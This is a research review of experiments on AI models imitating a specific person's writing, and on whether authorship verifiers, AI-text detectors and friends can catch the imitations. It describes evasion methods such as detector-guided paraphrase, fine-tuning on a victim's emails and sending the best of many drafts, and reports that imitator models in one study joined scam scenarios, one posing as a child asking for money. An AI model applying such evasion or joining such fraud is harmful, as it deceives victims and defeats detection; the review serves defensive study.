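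The models also kept habits of their own while imitating 100 different people. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier on word counts to sort the texts into seven groups, one for each model and one for humans. It was right 87% of the time on reviews written by, or in imitation of, people who were not in its training data. Some of that accuracy may come from apostrophe style, which an imitator can fix with one find-and-replace. Many of the most useful features were contractions such as "I've" and "don't", and several of them appear twice in the ranking, which suggests that the classifier was partly telling curly apostrophes from straight ones.

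### Why imitated emails passed in another experiment

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Catch Me If You Can?*, using the same model as Zeng and Nini, GPT-4o, and the same source of emails. Their verifiers accepted 96% of GPT-4o's imitated emails as written by the person it was imitating. Five other models did about as well.

The experiment covered 400 people: Enron employees, news reporters, Reddit users and bloggers. A separate model summarized each of their test texts. The imitator received the summary with five random samples of the person's writing and had to produce a text of similar length. The verifiers were two neural networks that Wang and colleagues had trained on pairs of human texts from the same collection. Each verifier compared the imitation with the original text and predicted whether the same person had written both.

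Wang and colleagues also ran four of the models without writing samples, telling them what the target had written about but not how the target writes.

| Kind of text | Correct verdicts on human pairs | Imitations accepted, no samples | Imitations accepted, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 89% | 85% | 96% |
| News articles | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| Reddit posts | 88% | 53% | 61% |
| Blog posts | 91% | 9% | 19% |

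The two right-hand columns are averages over those four models. In the third column, which matters most, the verifiers attributed emails to an employee 85% of the time even though the model that wrote them had never seen any of that employee's writing. The verifiers were most likely responding to content, and mostly not to the employee's style. A generated email about a particular gas contract resembles the real email about that contract, and employees who deal with different contracts are easy to tell apart by subject. News reporters also tend to cover their own fields, as Wang and colleagues point out. Bloggers probably write about similar everyday subjects, so a verifier trained on blogs has to rely more on style.

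One result doesn't fit this explanation. In a follow-up on a smaller set of emails, Wang and colleagues chose samples on the same topic as the text to be imitated, and acceptance fell from 95% to 81%. They suggest that samples on one topic show the model less of the author's range. The verifiers may have learned some mixture of topic, genre and style whose effects nobody has separated.

Wang and colleagues' other test better shows how much the samples helped. They trained networks to name the author of a text from the list of people in each collection, and checked whether the target was among the top five names. It was for 28% of the email imitations written without samples, 60% of those written with samples, and 80% of the employees' real emails. For blog posts the figures were 18%, 40% and 96%. The models learned something about each person, but their imitations fell well short of the real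 writing in both emails and blogs. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, also flagged most of the imitations as machine-written.

The two experiments on Enron emails differ in several ways that could change the verdict.

| | Zeng and Nini | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the imitator wrote | A rewrite of a text by somebody else | A new text from a summary of one by the target |
| What the verifier compared it with | The target's known writing | The real text behind the summary |
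| Topic words | Masked for three of the six verifiers | Visible |
| Output | Calibrated likelihood ratio | Same author or not |

The source text probably matters most. Zeng and Nini's imitations used content from another writer, which makes a verifier more likely to reject them, while those of Wang and colleagues used the target's own content, which makes it more likely to accept them. Masking cannot be the whole explanation, because Zeng and Nini's three neural networks were given the original words and still rejected most of the imitations.

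Because AdHominem is calibrated, its ratios near zero mean that the evidence in the texts favoured neither side. A verifier that had to answer yes or no would have given a definite verdict in each case, and about half of those verdicts would have been wrong.

Real attacks lie between the two designs. A stranger who wants Ruth's bank to make a transfer has to invent the content. Someone who has taken over her mailbox can write about a real invoice, to the right colleague, in an existing thread, and a verifier that relies on topic will tend to accept the message. Masking the topic protects against this, but it also discards evidence that is useful when nobody is imitating anyone, as LUAR's results on news articles show. The most useful experiment still missing would be to test a masked and calibrated verifier such as LambdaG on imitations like those of Wang and colleagues.

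Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) also report high success rates in *Masks and Mimicry*. They used openly available models to rewrite fan fiction in the styles of five authors and fooled a verifier up to 78% of the time, though the rate varied widely between authors. Their models were much weaker than GPT-4o, so the high figure probably has more to do with the verifier than with the quality of the imitations. As in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the verifier was a neural network trained on other texts by the same people it was later tested on.

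Researchers usually calibrate on human texts, so even a masked and calibrated verifier compares Ruth with strangers rather than with an imitator. An investigator who suspects an AI imitator could have several models imitate Ruth and add their texts to the "different author" examples used for calibration. None of these four studies did this.

### Which targets are easier to imitate

Gupta and Ishihara compared the 100 reviewers to find out why some were easier to imitate. The best predictor was how alike a person's six reviews were, with more consistent reviewers imitated more closely. The rank correlation was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for both GPT models and Grok. For DeepSeek it was 0.23, which could have been due to chance. How far a person's style was from other people's made no reliable difference.

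Consistent writers are easier to imitate partly because of how imitation was measured. Gupta and Ishihara scored an imitation by its distance from the target's reviews. If those reviews vary widely, no text can be close to all of them, not even the target's next genuine review. A fixed cut-off therefore also rejects more of an inconsistent writer's own texts, so consistency makes a person easier both to verify and to imitate. The 100 reviewers were the most consistent of the 2,144, so an average reviewer would probably have been harder to imitate than the acceptance rates suggest.

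Imitations are also easier to detect in some kinds of text than in others. Of the three kinds that Zeng and Nini tried, the verifiers gave their least confident verdicts on imitated emails and their most confident on imitated tweets. Wang and colleagues found the same order, with imitations of emails and news far more successful than imitations of forum and blog posts, although topic inflates their figures. LambdaG's results on human texts fit this pattern. It correctly judged 96% of chat logs, 91% of emails and 71% of news articles. The conventions of a formal genre leave writers fewer choices, so people differ less from one another and an imitator has less to get right. By this reasoning, Ruth's hasty text messages should be harder to imitate than her business letters.

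### Fine-tuning, long samples and repeated attempts

Most of these experiments imitated a person by prompting alone. Wang and colleagues left out fine-tuning because ordinary users supply few samples and a separate model for each user costs too much. Those are good reasons for a company that sells a writing assistant, but they apply less to a criminal with one target, and the student models of Yang and colleagues needed only 73 records of a learner's English. Alperin and colleagues did fine-tune a model on individual authors, but they used a version of the old GPT-2 and only a handful of stories by each person. Fine-tuning a strong model on thousands of Ruth's messages should teach it the phrases she repeats, a feature the prompted imitations lacked. These studies don't show whether LambdaG would still reject the result.

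The samples in the prompts were short. Gupta and Ishihara gave their models about 2,100 words at a time. Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from two to ten and found that it made little difference, which suggests that the models had enough examples at that scale. But someone with access to a mailbox could use far more than ten emails, and nobody in these experiments tried hundreds.

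The disputed texts, by contrast, were long. Gupta and Ishihara's reviews ran to about 700 words, and Zeng and Nini joined tweets into texts of 500 tokens. A message asking for a money transfer may contain thirty words. A verifier that confidently rejects a 700-word imitation may not have enough text to judge a message that short, so the high rejection rates can't be assumed to apply to it.

Anyone can download LUAR, so an imitator can also generate many drafts, score them all and send the best. If each of Claude Opus's drafts had a 2.5% chance of passing and the drafts were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one in a batch of 100 would pass. The real figure would vary, since some targets may be almost impossible to imitate and others fairly easy. Zeng and Nini leave this kind of feedback to future work, and Gupta and Ishihara propose rounds in which the imitator and the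 verifier both improve. Until someone runs such a test, the published rejection rates apply only to an imitator who sends the first draft. An investigator can make it harder to find a draft that passes by using a second verifier that works on different evidence, and by comparing the message with texts by Ruth that the imitator is unlikely to have seen.

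## Experiments with AI-text detectors, imitation and paraphrase

An AI-text detector may catch a message that matches Ruth's style well enough to pass a verifier. But the two tests are not independent, because detectors respond to a style that most machine text shares, and an imitator moves away from that style as it gets closer to Ruth's.

### What a detector measures

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They use a language model, not necessarily the one that wrote the text, to calculate the probability p of each token after the tokens before it. The usual summary is the perplexity:

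perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p)

where n is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Machine text usually has a lower perplexity than human text, because the word that one model picks is often a word that another model rates as likely. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, used this measure alone to separate ChatGPT's answers from people's answers to the same questions, with an AUROC of about 0.91. Two refinements that appear often in research are Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two models, and Fast-DetectGPT, which compares the probability of each token with those of the alternatives.

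Ruth's "cant make 3 oclock, trains stuck, will ring tmrw" has a high perplexity because "tmrw" is a far less likely word than "tomorrow". An imitator that copies her spelling raises the perplexity of its own text too. A text can also have both low perplexity and the wide vocabulary that Zeng and Nini found in imitations, since each word can be predictable from its context even if the text rarely repeats words.

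Other detectors, including the commercial ones Pangram and Originality.ai, are neural networks that learn their own features from texts labelled as human or AI. Pangram's developers report that they repeatedly search for human texts that the network mistakes for AI and train it on those, to push the false-positive rate towards zero. Epoch AI, a research group, describes GPTZero, a third commercial detector, as measuring perplexity and how much it varies across a text, but *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls it a trained classifier.

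How well a trained detector works depends heavily on its training texts. When Baidya and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of answers and tested them on another, every type of detector lost between 0.05 and 0.30 of AUROC. One network that was nearly perfect on its own collection did little better than guessing on the other. If a detector was trained on essays, its published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on Ruth's text messages.

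### Imitations of 99 known writers

In July 2026 Epoch AI published a test of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, five by each of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. All were written before 2022, when ChatGPT had not yet been released. Epoch AI showed each author's five passages to three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each model to write a new piece in the same style on a subject it chose. The same model then wrote about that subject from a plain request, such as one for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 ordinary AI texts.

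| Texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plainly prompted AI texts missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| All imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations of fiction missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations of blogs missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations of scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Prompting for a particular person's style raised the detectors' miss rate from at most 1% to between 10% and 18%. Pangram caught 90% of the imitations without flagging a single human passage, so the total variation distance between the imitations and the human passages must be around 0.9 or more at a length of 500 words.

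A flag from Pangram is stronger evidence that a passage is AI-written than a pass is that a human wrote it. Pangram made no errors on 495 human passages, so its true false-positive rate on such writing is probably below about 0.6%. That makes a flag at least 150 times as likely for one of these imitations as for a human passage. A pass is only about ten times as likely for a human passage as for an imitation, and about four times as likely in scientific writing. Neither result helps distinguish an imitator from Ruth herself using a chatbot to write her message.

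Scientific prose was the hardest genre for all three detectors, just as formal genres are harder for verifiers. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations, including 16 of its 33 scientific pieces, but only 5% of those by each of the other two models. Gupta and Ishihara had found that an earlier Gemini model copied whole sentences from its samples, and a detector should classify a copied human sentence as human. Epoch AI does not report a search for copied sentences, so copying may explain some of Gemini's success. Gemini's copying cannot explain all the misses, since Originality.ai missed GPT-5.5's imitations most often, at 27%.

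Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted this as a miss because none of the passages was mixed. An investigator would be unlikely to clear a text with that label, and counting it as a detection lowers Pangram's miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

Of Originality.ai's 19 false positives, 16 were in fiction, where it wrongly flagged one passage in ten. Some of the passages came from the same work, so a few writers may account for many of the errors. If so, the detector would keep flagging those writers' work.

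Two features of the design favoured the imitator. The writers were well known, so the models may have been trained on their work, and each model could choose a subject that suited it. Someone posing as Ruth must copy a private person and say a particular thing. The design also favoured the detectors in two ways. The passages were much longer than a typical message, and Epoch AI scored only one draft per author and model, whereas an imitator can try out many drafts on a detector, as it can on a verifier.

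### The manner of an assistant

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model to continue all kinds of text, most of it written by people. Then they train it further to follow instructions and give answers that users like, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Nearly everyone who writes with AI uses an instruction-tuned model.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues compared the two kinds on the same task. They gave both versions of Llama-3-8B (a small open model from Meta) the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages to continue, then ran GPTZero and Pangram on the continuations alone. Each detector returns a probability that the text is human.

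| Writer of the continuation | Average probability of "human", GPTZero | Average probability of "human", Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

These are average scores, so the 98.8% does not mean that 98.8% of the continuations passed. The gap is still very large, and it was similar for Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Texts looked slightly less human when they continued a sentence written by an AI instead of a person, but the gap between base and instruction-tuned models remained.

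A machine wrote every one of these continuations, so the detectors must have been responding to something that instruction tuning adds, not to machine origin itself. Other researchers have found that instruction tuning makes answers longer and more flattering, and that human raters favour headings, lists and bold type. Developers presumably train detectors mostly on chatbot text, because that is what teachers and editors receive, and a detector trained this way can do very well by learning the chatbots' style.

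Developers could add base-model text to the training data, and Xu, Zhong and colleagues urge them to model this difference explicitly. This may not help much, because pretraining aims to make a model's probabilities match those of human text, which leaves a detector fewer differences to detect. A detector that tried to catch base-model text might have to wrongly flag more human writers.

A base model by itself is poorly suited to impersonation because it continues text but does not reliably carry out an instruction such as "ask the accounts department to pay this invoice by Friday". However, Xu, Zhong and colleagues also found that further training on ordinary text, without any detector involved, was enough to make the output look human again. Ruth's old emails are ordinary text, so someone who trains a model on them to learn her habits may remove the assistant's manner without intending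 to.

### Models trained on one author's books

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. The prompt contained twenty sample excerpts, a description of the author's voice and an outline of the content. For 30 living authors, they also bought the complete works and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books.

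| Texts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts by human writers | 0% | 0% |
| Imitations by prompting (150) | 97% | 91% |
| Imitations by fine-tuned models (30) | 3% | 0% |

Prompting failed here almost as badly as it later did with fiction in Epoch AI's test, although the prompt was much richer. Fine-tuning reversed the result. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so the 3% flagged is one text out of 30, and the true rate could be as high as about 17%. Chakrabarty and colleagues also counted a text as flagged only if the detector's score reached 0.9, so some of the excerpts that passed may still have had fairly high scores. Neither limitation comes close to explaining the gap of more than 90 percentage points between prompting and fine-tuning.

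The loss of the assistant's manner explains the result better than copying does. Before fine-tuning, the density of clichés was one of the traits that linked a high detector score to a low rating from expert readers, and that link almost vanished after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no verbatim reuse of phrases from the training books in the excerpts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the excerpts scored between 0.16 and 0.23 for word sequences shared with the authors' own excerpts.

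Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost only $25 to $276 per author, with a median of $81. Even the cheapest case implies a training set of nearly 0.9 million tokens. That is more than most people's correspondence, though an employee who writes twenty 60-word emails every working day would reach it in a little over two years. Readers' preference for the fine-tuned excerpts did not depend on how much the author had written, but none of the 30 authors had written as little as a typical private person. The smallest amount of training text that removes the AI assistant's manner is unknown.

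*Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* also found that three research detectors were worse at detecting a model's text after further training had shifted its style towards human writing. Pangram's developers have updated their detector since Chakrabarty and colleagues used it. Epoch AI tested a 2026 version, but only on prompted imitations, so the 10% miss rate doesn't show how often the detector would miss imitations from a fine-tuned model.

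### Rewriting a text to escape detection

An imitator can also rewrite a model's output without changing the model, but plain rewriting often fails to evade detectors. Baidya and colleagues took 200 AI-written answers from each of two collections and had a small language model rewrite them lightly to sound less formulaic. They ran five detectors on both versions. In nine of the ten combinations of detector and collection, the rewritten answers were easier to detect, with one detector's AUROC rising from 0.953 to 0.995. In the tenth, the AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.951, although Baidya and colleagues write that the pattern held without exception.

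The proposed explanation is that the rewriting model adds its own patterns to those already in the text. A second, heavier rewrite lowered the AUROC below its starting value in eight of the ten combinations, but it stayed at 0.85 or higher in all eight. The original answers came from old models and the rewriting model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a current model might do better at both strengths of rewriting.

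Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, distinguished AI rewrites of machine text from AI rewrites of human text, which are usually grouped together as "rewriting". Starting from 1,800 human texts, they had four small open models write new texts, rewrite those machine texts, and rewrite the human ones. They set each detector to flag 1% of the original human texts.

| Texts | Caught by Fast-DetectGPT | Caught by Binoculars |
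|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 91% | 94% |
| Written by a model, then rewritten by the same model | 78% | 83% |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by a model | 31% | 15% |

Detectors catch most of a model's rewrites of its own text but miss most of its rewrites of a person's text, even though a model chose the final wording of both. Perrone and Romano think this reflects both the origin of the content and how much the rewrite changed. Somebody who holds Ruth's old emails could exploit this gap by having a model adapt one of them instead of composing a new message. For the same reason, these detectors will miss many texts that a person drafted and a chatbot polished.

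Adversarial paraphrase is more effective because a detector guides the rewriting model towards wordings that score as human. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight research detectors in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, using only one of them as the guide. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it cut the share of AI texts that the detectors caught by 88% on average. Plain paraphrase raised that share by 9% on RADAR and 15% on Fast-DetectGPT, while adversarial paraphrase lowered it by 64% on RADAR and 99% on Fast-DetectGPT.

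Cheng and colleagues argue that the effect carries over because good detectors all converge on the same description of human writing, so a text that passes one will pass the rest. If that were fully true, running a second detector would add nothing. Their eight detectors did not include any commercial product or any detector based on writing style.

Rewriting also changes some of the meaning. Cheng and colleagues report that the loss of quality was mostly slight, but their judge was GPT-4o, which can be lenient. In one of their examples, the original text described an upgrade as available only "for initial support", and the guided rewrite made it available only "through limited channels". GPT-4o rated this rewrite as highly as the plain rewrite. Xu, Zhong and colleagues studied repeated rewriting by lightly adapted base models and found that each round made a text look more human to the commercial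 detectors but moved it further from its original meaning. Such changes may do no harm in an essay about addiction, but in a fraudulent message that gives an amount, an account number and a deadline, one changed detail can ruin the fraud or alert the recipient.

### Which traces survive evasion

In *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) studied whether evading one kind of detector means evading them all. The paper is the first version of the one on stylistic fingerprints that they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their texts were Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and blog snippets of 32 to 128 tokens (roughly 25 to 100 words), much closer in length to Ruth's messages than Epoch AI's passages are.

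The experiments used standard detectors and one based on writing style. The style-based detector relies on a style embedding, as LUAR does, but its reference sample comes from a machine, so it measures how close a message is to machine writing rather than to Ruth's, as a verifier would.

Rivera Soto and colleagues then attacked the detectors by training Mistral-7B, a small open model, to prefer whichever of its own answers a given detector scored as more human. The table gives the AUROC of each detector on the model's Reddit comments.

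| Comments by Mistral-7B | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Style-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| After training against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| After training against the style-based detector | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Training against Fast-DetectGPT also defeated Binoculars, as Cheng and colleagues' argument predicts, since both detectors rely on word probabilities. The training did not affect the style-based detector. The trained model ended one comment with "A testament to George R.R. Martin's captivating narrative", which still reads like a chatbot's writing even though it evades a test of predictability.

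An AUROC of 0.18 is well below 0.5, so Fast-DetectGPT now usually scored a human comment as more machine-like than one from the trained model. The training had overcorrected, as Starbuck did with his semicolons. An investigator who suspected this could reverse the detector's scores and get an AUROC of 0.82, higher than before the attack.

In the 2026 version, Rivera Soto and colleagues tried more evasion methods, including prompting and several kinds of rewriting. The style-based detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 across them, and the other detectors averaged 0.66, 0.70 and 0.73. Most of that gap existed before any evasion, because the other detectors had reached only 0.65 to 0.79 on texts this short. More important, evasion barely lowered the style-based detector's AUROC.

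The detector had an advantage, because its 100 sample texts came from the original, unmodified model. An investigator seldom knows which model an impostor used. Rivera Soto and colleagues therefore also tested the detector on three newer models, with samples from one model and disputed texts from another. They measured the AUROC only over false-positive rates up to 1%, the range that matters for an accusation. It was between 0.81 and 0.92 when the models matched and between 0.75 and 0.91 when they did not. Instruction-tuned models seem to share most of the fingerprint. This fits the finding about the assistant's manner, but it doesn't show whether the style-based detector would work on a base model trained on one person's writing.

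Asking a chatbot whether a text is machine-made is no substitute for a detector. In the same study, Qwen3-14B did no better than chance on unaltered AI comments (AUROC 0.50), with or without labelled examples in its prompt. Results depend on the model and the text. Baidya and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.91 from GPT-4o mini on longer answers, but a simple perplexity score did as well.

### Rewriting towards one person

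Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that training against the style-based detector failed because people's styles vary so much. If one author writes entirely in capitals and another entirely in lower case, a model trained to resemble both receives contradictory signals and learns neither style. An imitator of Ruth doesn't have this problem because it has only one style to match.

To test this, they built a model that rewrites machine text in a given person's style, using sixteen of that person's texts as samples, and also trained it to avoid detection. Its output contains mistakes that readers take as signs of a human writer. Where the original AI review had a blender making smoothies "to perfection", the rewrite had it reaching "a perfect consistancy", called it "soo much quieter" and recommended it to anybody upgrading "there kitchen appliances". Because the model can imitate human mistakes,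 spelling mistakes alone no longer show that a person typed the message. They can help identify an imitation of Ruth only if they differ from the mistakes she makes.

This rewriting defeated every detector in the study, including the style-based one, when the detector had only a single text to judge. It also kept the meaning fairly well on average, scoring 0.86 for similarity to the original, where 1 is the same meaning. A plain paraphrase by GPT-4o mini scored 0.93, and TinyStyler, an earlier tool for copying a person's style, scored 0.78. Individual rewrites could still change the tone or add to the text. One rewrite of some advice on video-game equipment made a caution about overspending much cruder, and another added "I'm not even kidding" at the end.

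### Many documents from one source

Rivera Soto and colleagues then gave the detectors several texts at a time and averaged the scores. In theory, any fixed difference between two writers will show up given enough texts, and in this test it did. The table shows their results for blog snippets by the newer models, again counting only false-positive rates up to 1%. The AUROC is rescaled so that 0.5 still means guessing. A value of x means the detector catches a fraction of about 2x − 1 of the machine texts, averaged over those false-positive rates.

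| Snippets per decision | AUROC, unaltered AI text | Share caught | AUROC, rewritten towards a person | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.907 | about 81% | 0.590 | about 18% |
| 5 | 1.000 | all | 0.868 | about 74% |
| 10 | 1.000 | all | 0.976 | about 95% |
| 25 | 1.000 | all | 1.000 | all |
| 50 | 1.000 | all | 1.000 | all |

The best detector missed four out of five rewritten texts when it had one snippet to work with, but with ten snippets the best detector caught nearly all of them. The best detector was chosen separately for each number of snippets, so an investigator who had to pick one in advance might do worse.

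Blogs were the easiest case for the detectors. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute this to training data, since they had trained the rewriting model on Reddit comments and blogs are more formal. With ten texts per decision, the AUROC on rewritten text was 0.676 for Reddit comments and 0.621 for Amazon reviews, so the best detector caught only about 35% and 24% of the batches. It caught every batch of unaltered text. In the 2025 version, which used older models and a looser measure, the rewritten Reddit comments still evaded detection at fifty texts, while comments from the model trained against Fast-DetectGPT became detectable at five. An imitator trained on Ruth's emails and writing more of them would resemble the Reddit case, so an investigator should expect to need dozens of messages or more.

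One long document can't replace many short ones. Rivera Soto and colleagues also rewrote 250 essays and measured how well detectors did as they received more paragraphs of each essay. One form of rewriting was fully detectable from three paragraphs. The best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.74 on another form, even with five paragraphs, which corresponds to catching about half of the essays. This is probably because paragraphs of one essay are not independent texts.

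To compare methods with one number, the 2025 version turned Chakraborty and colleagues' formula around. If a detector reaches an AUROC of A with n texts, the estimated overlap between human and machine writing is

overlap = 1 − √(ln(2/(1 − A))/n)

An AUROC of 0.9 from 50 texts gives an overlap of about 0.76. The same AUROC from 5 texts gives about 0.23, because reaching it with fewer texts requires a bigger difference. Rivera Soto and colleagues combined the estimates for batches of 1 to 200 Reddit comments into a score between 0 and 1. For the style-based detector, the score was 0.78 after rewriting towards a specific person and 0.00 after every other kind of evasion, including prompting, plain paraphrase and training against a detector. Because the original formula is conservative, the score is better for ranking methods than for measuring the true distance. Of the methods ranked, only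 rewriting towards a specific person substantially narrowed the stylistic gap.

Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that decisions should concern a source, such as a student or an account, and rest on several samples of its writing. Their experiment doesn't quite test that advice. Their test collections contain one text per author, so a batch seems to have mixed the writing of many people, and one person's oddities would cancel out. When all the messages come from one person, such as Ruth, averaging reduces the random variation between messages but not a constant difference between Ruth and other people.

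Suppose a detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1, human messages average 0, machine messages average 0.5, and the cut-off is halfway between, at 0.25. Ruth writes rather formally, and her own messages average 0.4.

| Messages averaged | Chance of wrongly flagging a typical person | Chance of wrongly flagging Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 56% |
| 25 | 11% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 93% |

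With more messages, the detector becomes more reliable for the typical person and misjudges Ruth more consistently. The figures are invented, but something similar may have happened to the fiction writers whom Originality.ai flagged. An investigator can check for this by running the same detector on messages that Ruth certainly wrote, preferably from before she could have used a chatbot, and seeing whether the disputed batch scores higher. The investigator therefore still needs a reference sample. In this example, Ruth's average is 0.1 from the machine's, and it would take 400 known messages to bring the standard error of her average down to half that gap.

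## Experiments with human judges who know the target

Ruth's brother could notice that a text in her name sounds wrong without 400 known messages to compare it with. He remembers how she writes, and he knows things that no style embedding records, such as what she thinks of her landlord and where she spent last weekend. Several research groups have tested how well friends, relatives and colleagues can tell an AI imitation from the person they know.

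### Passing as some human

An imitator of Ruth must at least pass as human, which is now the easier half of the task. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with 126 students and 158 paid online participants in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. After up to five minutes of chat, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games. In a later run with 15-minute chats, interrogators picked GPT-5 in 59% of games.

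GPT-4.5 did this only when its prompt told it to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without that persona it won 36% of games. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts, so the model was playing a character that suited it. The interrogators had never met either witness and could only compare both with their own idea of how people write, so any believable 19-year-old could pass. An imitator of Ruth has to write like Ruth, and her brother can compare it with what he knows of her. A model can seem more human than most people by matching a general expectation of how people write, but Ruth may not write that way herself.

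The students, who shared a campus, were harder to fool than the online participants. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 69% of games and Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same persona, in 45%, compared with 76% and 65% for the online participants. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could ask about the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. The two groups also differed in age and in the questions they asked, so this is only weak evidence that shared knowledge helps.

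### Three minutes with somebody you know

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitators of 12 people from their private messages. Then 114 people, from acquaintances to close relatives of those 12, held more than 1,000 three-minute chats and judged whether each partner was the real person or an imitator.

Some imitators were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, fine-tuned on the target's messages. Others were larger commercial models whose prompt included one sample chat of 15 to 38 messages. Most also had a memory program that summarizes the target's old conversations and fetches the summaries relevant to the current one.

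| Chat partner | Share of chats in which the judge accepted it as the person |
|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% |
| Llama, trained on the full message history, with memory | 44.4% |
| Llama, trained on the full message history, no memory | 42.1% |
| Llama, trained on 4,000 examples, with memory | 35.1% |
| Llama, trained on 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0% |
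| o1, prompted, with memory | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.4% |

Shi and colleagues write that 500 training examples can be enough to beat the best prompted models, but in their results, their small model tied with Claude and clearly beat only the two OpenAI models. That is still striking for a small model and less than $5 of computing. The memory added two points to the pass rate, well within the margin of error. It mattered more on personal topics, such as a favourite holiday, where it raised the average humanness rating from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7.

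The judges also rejected the real person in 29.5% of chats, so one friend's verdict is weak evidence. They rejected the best imitator in 55.6%, so a friend is about 1.9 times as likely to decide "this is an AI" when talking to that imitator as when talking to the real person. A friend is about 1.6 times as likely to accept the real person as to accept the imitator. If five friends each talked to the suspect account and all rejected it, the likelihood ratio in favor of an imitator would be about 24, provided that their judgments were independent. They probably would not be, because all five would notice the same odd phrases.

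The judges' accuracy depended on how often they texted with the target and how much they had used AI. Being close to the target did not reliably help, and some friends and siblings who seldom texted the target did badly. A brother who talks to Ruth every Sunday but rarely gets a message from her doesn't know how she types. The judges were mostly computer science students in their early twenties. They knew they might be talking to an AI, which would have made them more suspicious than someone getting an ordinary message from a relative.

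Shi and colleagues also tested whether the models would commit fraud. The models often refused direct requests to cheat someone, but all of them eventually took part in scenarios that involved asking for money. In one example, Claude posed as somebody's child after a car accident and asked "mom" for help with more than $2,000 in medical bills.

### An imitator against the target's friends

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI imitator with human ones. In its Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players who use false names. One is the target, who behaves normally, and the other is an impersonator. All three know each other. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the interrogator then guesses which player is the target.

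Wellyanto and colleagues first had ten groups of three friends play without any AI. The interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is too close to half to rule out guessing. Yet on average they put their chance of being right at 80%.

The researchers then built an impersonator of the paper's lead author, using Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. The prompt contained his results on a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, a search program added 50 passages from an archive of 434,085 messages that he had exchanged between 2013 and 2024. The judges were 20 friends who had known him for 2 to 13 years and thought that all the players were human.

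When a friend and the system both posed as the target, the interrogator picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. The interrogator picked the target in 13 of 20 rounds when he played against the system himself.

Neither result differs reliably from chance. At the 5% level, a ten-round test needs a split of at least 9 to 1, and a twenty-round test at least 15 to 5. The 95% interval for the friends' success against the system runs from 43% to 82%, so they may have been guessing, or they may be able to spot it four times in five. If their true rate is 65%, a study would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of showing that they do better than guessing.

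The study makes it unlikely that old friends would expose such a system nearly every time. It can't establish that the system imitates him better than his friends do, or that it is indistinguishable from him. Wellyanto and colleagues had only one target, and he supplied the autobiography, which a victim of impersonation would not do. In the rounds against the system, he also had to answer two chats at once, so he may not have written quite as he usually does. When asked afterwards whether any player could have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it.

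### The same replies before friends and strangers

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of knowing the target from that of knowing people in general. A volunteer provided about ten years of private messages, which the researchers used to build five imitators from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One used only fine-tuning, two looked up old messages without fine-tuning, and two did both. Judges saw the volunteer's own reply to a question mixed with the five imitations and ranked all six by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. Seven judges had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile.

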